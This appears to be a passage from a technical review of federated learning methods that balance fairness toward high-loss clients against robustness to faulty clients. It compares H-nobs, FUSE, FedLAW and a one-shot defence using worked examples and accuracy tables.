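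On skin lesions, the median lowers the worst-served centre's score by almost seven points, even though there is no fault to guard against. On heart disease, it raises the worst-served hospital's score by three points, so the rules don't always harm whoever is worst off. They reduce the influence of whichever hospital sends the most distant updates, which may be small or large. In the heart data it was a Swiss hospital with 30 patients, whose influence under the median was about half its equal share. In the skin data it was the largest centre, with 53% of the images. The smallest centre's accuracy there rose from 76.6% under averaging to 91.3% under the geometric median.

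When hospitals are weighted by their number of patients, one with more than half the patients determines the median alone. In the skin data, this lowered accuracy at one of the other hospitals to 43.1%, compared with 74.3% under a weighted average.

Malkani also made one hospital at a time faulty and averaged the results over several attacks. On breast cancer, plain averaging lost 8.8 points and the robust rules lost 1.5 to 2.9. On skin lesions, averaging lost 9.4 points and the robust rules lost 2.2 to 5.5. Some of the loss comes from missing data, which no filter can restore. When the largest skin centre attacked, the median lost 7.5 points because that centre's honest data were gone and 3.8 because of the attack. Averaging lost 10.6 points from the missing data and 8.5 from the attack.

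With only four hospitals, the protection largely disappeared. On the heart disease data, averaging lost 6.6 points under attack and the equally weighted robust rules lost 6.0 to 8.4. One attack, which kept its false updates within the normal range of the honest ones, reduced the worst-served honest hospital's accuracy by 9.5 points under the median and by 0.3 under plain averaging.

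## FUSE: removing faulty clients while keeping honest clients with high losses

Giving more weight to high losses makes the updates of badly served clients larger, so a filter is more likely to reject them. A few methods still combine this weighting with a filter when training one shared model. They are designed to remove faulty clients while keeping the honest ones that the weighting is meant to help.

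### Rejecting the longest updates

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) ask in *H-nobs* what makes fairness and robustness hard to achieve together, whether a method can guarantee both, and how much robustness reduces fairness. They trace the difficulty to differences between the clients' data. Their method uses the power rule, so client i multiplies its gradient by f_i^q before sending it. The server then discards a set number of the longest gradients and averages the rest.

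FUSE has convergence guarantees, proved separately for strongly convex, convex and non-convex losses. Its screening limits how far faulty updates can move the average. Suppose the server rejects the longest updates, as many as there are faulty clients. If a faulty update survives, the server must have rejected an honest one at least as long. So no surviving faulty update is longer than the longest honest one, whose length is R. With ten honest clients, four faulty ones and four rejections, the average of the remaining updates is at most 0.8R from the honest average.

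This protection requires the server to know how many clients may be faulty, and R must not be too large. The power rule tends to increase R. In the network of ten sensors, at w = 1, an ordinary sensor's gradient has length 2 and the tenth sensor's has length 18. Multiplying these by the losses, 1 and 81, gives 2 and 1,458, so the tenth update goes from nine times as long as the others to 729 times as long. A server that rejects one update will always reject this one, and the model ends at w = 0 instead of the power rule's 3.25. If the tenth room is a boiler room, the filter cancels the objective's entire benefit to it.

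The screen also misses faulty updates that have ordinary length but point in the wrong direction. It then rejects the longest honest updates instead, which tend to come from the clients with the highest losses.

### Why length cannot settle the matter

In *FUSE* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the server receives only the product of a client's loss weight and its training step, so a large update could come from a high loss or an enlarged step. With q = 1, a client with a loss of 3 and a step of length 1 sends an update of length 3, and so does a client with a loss of 1 that has tripled its step. Asking clients to report their losses separately would reveal more about their data, and the server could not check whether the reports were true.

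The direction of an update carries more information. Suppose that honest clients differ only in how common each class is in their data. A photograph of a cat is then much the same on every phone, although one phone may hold mostly cats and another mostly dogs. Let p_c be the share of class c in a client's data, ℓ_c the model's average loss on that class, and g_c the step that training on that class alone would produce. After one training step, the client sends

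u = f^q Σ p_c g_c, where f = Σ p_c ℓ_c.

This is a combination of the class directions g_c with nonnegative coefficients a_c = f^q p_c, which sum to f^q. Loss weighting changes the total of the coefficients but not their proportions.

For example, suppose the model's loss is 1 on cats and 3 on dogs. A client whose data is one quarter cats and three quarters dogs has a loss of 2.5. With q = 1, it sends 0.625 times the cat direction plus 1.875 times the dog direction. A server that knows both directions can recover these coefficients. Their total, 2.5, is the client's loss, and their proportions are its mix of classes. If the client makes its update ten times as long, the total rises to 25. If it reverses the update, fitting it would require both coefficients to be negative, which is not permitted.

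### The screening procedure

To find the class directions, the server needs a small set of correctly labelled examples. Each round then has five steps.

1. The server computes the current model's loss and training step for each class, using the trusted examples.
2. It fits each client's update as a non-negative combination of these steps. This gives a total weight and a misfit, the share of the update's squared length that the combination leaves unexplained.
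3. It rejects updates whose total weight is more than 2.5 times the median, up to the number of faulty clients it expects.
4. If it has rejections left, it uses them on the updates with the largest misfit.
5. It adds up the remaining updates and divides by the sum of their estimated loss weights, counting any weight below 1 as 1. This keeps high losses from making the step too long, without changing its direction.

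An earlier method, BOBA, also fits updates as mixtures of classes but requires the coefficients to sum to one. This requirement is correct when clients don't weight their updates by loss. On MNIST, Sun and colleagues measured a median misfit of 0.19 for honest updates with the requirement. When the clients applied the power rule, the median misfit rose to 1.08, which is worse than not fitting the update. Without the requirement, the median misfit was 0.18 in both cases.

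### Accuracy under seven attacks

The tests used CIFAR-10, MNIST, EMNIST-Balanced (handwritten characters in 47 classes) and AG News (news articles on four topics). Each round included ten clients drawn from 100 honest ones, plus four faulty clients when there was an attack. The server was given 20 trusted examples per class and the number of faulty clients. The seven attacks included heavy noise, exaggerated updates, reversed updates and updates that stayed close to the normal spread of honest ones.

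The table gives accuracy in per cent. For the worst attack, Sun and colleagues took the lowest accuracy among the seven attacks in each run, then averaged these values over up to five runs.

| Data | FUSE, no attack | Best rival, no attack | FUSE, worst attack | Best rival, worst attack | H-nobs, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.3 | 81.9 | 73.9 | 43.8 | 12.2 |
| MNIST | 93.8 | 96.4 | 92.4 | 88.5 | 14.8 |
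| EMNIST | 79.1 | 80.3 | 78.3 | 61.2 | 28.7 |
| AG News | 82.3 | 83.9 | 77.8 | 64.4 | 26.7 |

FUSE leads by 4 to 30 points under attack, but without an attack it loses one to three points on every data set except CIFAR-10. The H-nobs figures overstate its performance because they leave out the runs in which training failed under at least one attack, which were two or three of the five on each data set. One of FUSE's runs on AG News also failed.

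On the three image data sets, the best alternative to FUSE under attack was FLTrust, which compares each update with a step computed from trusted data. FLTrust had as many trusted examples as FUSE, so access to trusted data doesn't explain FUSE's lead. Krum and the trimmed mean, which used no trusted data, reached 21.7% and 13.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The tenth of clients with the lowest accuracy also did better under FUSE, at 63.6% compared with 30.5% under FLTrust.

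Sun and colleagues removed one part of FUSE at a time in a single shorter run on CIFAR-10. The complete method reached 77.5% under its worst attack. Removing the limit on total weight lowered this to 52.4%, and removing the final rescaling lowered it to 70.1%. Without the misfit test, training failed under one of the attacks. The rescaling is unrelated to detecting faults, so part of FUSE's advantage comes from better control of the step size.

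### Which clients the filters rejected

Sun and colleagues also counted the updates that each method rejected during the first 300 rounds. The next table shows the percentages rejected from the fifth of honest clients with the highest losses and from the faulty clients.

| Data | High-loss honest: H-nobs | High-loss honest: BOBA | High-loss honest: FUSE | Faulty: H-nobs | Faulty: BOBA | Faulty: FUSE |
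|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 35.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 63.3 | 27.1 | 98.7 |
| MNIST | 35.7 | 5.6 | 1.7 | 61.1 | 36.8 | 96.1 |
| EMNIST | 24.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 66.1 | 14.3 | 99.8 |
| AG News | 22.2 | 0.0 | 9.7 | 68.6 | 29.7 | 85.7 |

H-nobs rejects about a quarter to a third of the high-loss honest clients that its objective favours, and it rejected 91% of them under the worst attack on CIFAR-10. BOBA keeps these clients mainly because it rejects few clients at all. FUSE generally catches faulty updates and keeps high-loss honest ones, except on AG News. There, it caught none of the faulty updates under an attack that stays within the normal spread, although that attack did little damage, lowering accuracy by under four points. Under the attack where FUSE wrongly rejected the most on AG News, it rejected 68% of the high-loss honest updates.

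Rejections were rarer early in training, when honest losses were still close together. Over all rounds, FUSE discarded 4.8% of the weight belonging to the high-loss fifth on CIFAR-10 and 5.7% on MNIST. In the first 300 rounds, it discarded 0.2% and 1.5%.

The honest clients with high losses in these tests were also doing only slightly worse than the typical client. At one point in training that Sun and colleagues examined, the median honest loss on CIFAR-10 was 0.92, and nine tenths of honest losses were below 1.18. On AG News, the figures were 1.10 and 1.17. With q = 1, an honest client whose loss is more than 2.5 times the median looks like one that has exaggerated its update. In the sensor network at w = 1, the boiler room's loss is far above that threshold, at 81 times the median. The theorem behind FUSE guarantees perfect screening only if, among other conditions, every honest client's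 total weight is within a factor of about 1.6 of the honest median.

The same limit does cap the influence of a faulty client that sends a well-fitting update. As long as the server has rejections left, such a client's total weight can be at most 2.5 times the median, no matter how high a loss it falsely reports.

The tests don't show that the power rule helped any clients. In a single run on MNIST without attacks, FUSE reached 94.0% accuracy overall and 89.3% for the worst-served tenth of clients. A version that used the ordinary objective, without loss weighting, and required the coefficients to sum to one reached 96.6% and 92.1%. Slow training may explain much of the gap. MNIST losses soon fall to about 0.24, so the power rule makes each step about a quarter as long, and FUSE's rescaling never lengthens a step.

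### Where FUSE stops working

The server in the main tests knew exactly how many clients were faulty. On MNIST, when the server expected two faulty clients but there were four, worst-attack accuracy fell from 92.4% to 81.9%. When it expected four and there were none, it rejected four of the ten honest clients in every round. Average accuracy changed little, falling by 2.6 points on CIFAR-10 and rising by about one on EMNIST, but the high-loss clients kept only 53% to 79% of their weight.

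Sun and colleagues say this substantially reduces fairness, but on MNIST the accuracy for the worst-served tenth of clients fell by less than 0.1 points. Other clients had the same kinds of images as the rejected ones, so the model could learn from those instead. Accuracy would fall more for a rejected client whose data nobody else had.

Letting the number of rejections vary with the data reduced wrong rejections on clean data from 40% to 3–6%, but it also reduced the share of faulty updates caught from 88–97% to 71–79%.

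An attacker who knows both tests can design updates that pass them. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, accuracy midway through training was 21% with such an attack and 54% without it. Accuracy under attack then partly recovered, ending at 65.6%, compared with 82.4% without the attack. Sun and colleagues say that a better threshold would not solve this, because nothing the server measures distinguishes these updates from honest ones.

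For images, FUSE examines only the model's last layer. On CIFAR-10, the class directions account for 85% to 92% of the squared length of honest updates in that layer, but only 5% to 25% across the whole network. Attacks on the parameters outside the last layer made training fail on all three image data sets. Screening every parameter did not prevent the failure on CIFAR-10.

None of the seven attacks involves wrong labels, which badly damaged the tilted loss in the *Ditto* experiments. FUSE might catch a client that has swapped cats and dogs, because its cat photographs push the model towards "dog" and its update would probably fit the trusted directions badly. But an honest client for which the correct answers are different would fit just as badly. Such a case, like the earlier boiler room example, falls outside the assumption that each class looks the same everywhere. FUSE does tolerate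 differences in appearance. When clients had rotated, recoloured or degraded photographs, it rejected only 1.4% to 2.0% of honest updates, although the trusted photographs were unaltered.

### FedLAW lowers the weight of high-loss clients

Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, need no trusted data. Their method, FedLAW, treats the mixture weights as something to learn along with the model:

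min over w and λ of Σ λ_i f_i(w).

FedLAW minimises over the client weights λ, whereas a worst-case objective maximises over them. To exclude b of the n clients, Parsa and colleagues allow at most n − b non-zero weights and cap each at 1/(n − b), which turns FedLAW's objective into the trimming rule.

The algorithm differs from plain trimming because it also uses gradients. The server makes a trial step with the current weights and sends the resulting model to the clients, which return their losses and gradients on it. Each client then gets the score

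λ_i + αβ ⟨g_i, ḡ⟩ − β f_i,

where g_i is the client's original gradient, ḡ is the weighted average gradient at the trial model, f_i is the loss it reported there, and α and β are step sizes. The server keeps the n − b highest scores. The middle term favours clients that agree with the average direction, which helps against an attacker that reports an honest loss but sends a reversed gradient. The last term lowers the score of any client with a high loss.

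In the sensor network at w = 1, the ten gradients cancel, so the middle term is zero and only the losses matter. The tenth sensor has a loss of 81 and the others have a loss of 1, so FedLAW drops the tenth, whether or not it is accurate, and the model moves to w = 0. A looser cap would let the remaining weights vary, but the loss term would still give more weight to clients whose losses are already low.

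FedLAW's error bound grows with the differences between honest clients' expected losses. Parsa and colleagues report that these differences are usually very small in practice, even when the clients' data vary a lot. If so, the loss term rarely harms honest clients, but a worst-case objective would also have little to correct.

The method works well as a defence. With 200 clients, 40% of them using flipped labels, it reached 70.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 62.2% for the best competing method. These figures are averages, so they don't show how the model performed for honest clients with unusual data.

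### Reporting a loss that is too low

A dishonest client can gain weight under a minimax objective by reporting a loss that is too high, and under FedLAW by reporting one that is too low. To limit the damage, Parsa and colleagues suggest that the server discard suspiciously low reported losses, shorten long updates, and cap each client's weight.

A faulty client that slightly understates its loss can still get past the first of these. Parsa and colleagues argue that this works only temporarily, because the client's extra weight makes its disagreement with the honest clients more visible in later rounds. In their experiment, the weights of faulty clients that understated their losses still fell to nearly zero, but later.

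The argument depends on honest clients sharing a clear direction that a faulty client's update can disagree with. Suppose training with the ten sensors starts from w = 1, and a broken tenth sensor reports a loss just below the others'. The gradients cancel, so FUSE keeps the tenth sensor and removes an accurate one. The model then settles at w = 10/9, where the gradients of the nine remaining sensors cancel, and FUSE never removes the broken sensor. Shortening long updates would reduce the broken sensor's influence.

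Parsa and colleagues prove a separate bound for clients that falsify both their losses and their gradients. It has an extra term, absent from the bound for false gradients alone, that grows with the average honest loss. With 200 clients, 80 of them faulty, an average honest loss of 0.3 and a step size of 0.1, this term alone allows an error of about 18 in the average gradient. The theorem guarantees a useful direction only if the honest gradient is longer than the total error, so the guarantee is weak here.

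H-nobs and FUSE don't require clients to report their losses separately, but clients still calculate their own loss weights. A client that overstates its loss sends a larger update, which H-nobs may reject and FUSE may accept up to its limit. Understating the loss only reduces the client's influence.

### A defence for clients that report only once

In all these methods, the server can observe clients over many rounds. *Robust Server Defense Against Unreliable Clients in One-Shot Fair Collaborative Machine Learning* (Wu, Curtis and Robinson, 2026) considers a system in which each client sends a single processed or synthetic data set and then takes no further part. If that data set is biased, the server can't correct the model in a later round.

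The server starts with a set of client weights and fits a model to the weighted data. It then calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the model, adjusts the weights, and repeats. It uses trusted examples to choose weights that make the model accurate and fair. Wu and colleagues report better fairness with little loss of accuracy, even when most clients are unreliable.

Here, "fair" means that demographic groups are treated equally, with either the same rate of positive predictions in each group or the same rate among people who should get one. During training, the method approximates this by limiting the covariance between group membership and a person's distance from the model's decision boundary. A worst-case objective instead compares losses between clients. A model could approve the same share of men and women for loans and still be wrong about most customers of one bank,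 so removing clients whose data favour one sex might not help the client with the highest loss.

### What the server has to know

| Method | Outside information | Effect of a high loss on an honest client |
|---|---|---|
| H-nobs | Number of faulty clients | Longer update, so more likely to be rejected |
| FUSE | Number of faulty clients and trusted examples of every class | More weight, if the update fits and its total weight is within the limit |
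| FedLAW | Number of faulty clients, plus losses that clients report | Lower score |
| One-shot defence | Trusted examples from every client, with group membership | None directly |

FUSE's trusted set is easy to collect for a task with few classes. At 20 examples per class, it has 200 photographs for CIFAR-10 and 80 articles for AG News, and on MNIST even one example per class gave 90.3% under the worst attack. The set is harder to collect for next-word prediction, because every word is a class. A keyboard model with 10,000 words would need 200,000 trusted examples at 20 per class, and the server would have to fit 10,000 directions to each update. With only 4 to 47 classes, screening 14 updates took about 1.4 seconds a round, compared with 0.003 seconds for H-nobs.

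The source of the trusted examples matters here, as it does for Konstantinov and Lampert's trusted data set. Of the four requirements, only Wu and colleagues' could separate a boiler room from a broken sensor, because it includes trusted examples from every client. They acknowledge that such data may not be available, and suggest a set about 0.5% the size of each client's own data. For the 413 people with doctorates in Mohri and colleagues' income data, that would be two people, too few to show whether the data were biased.
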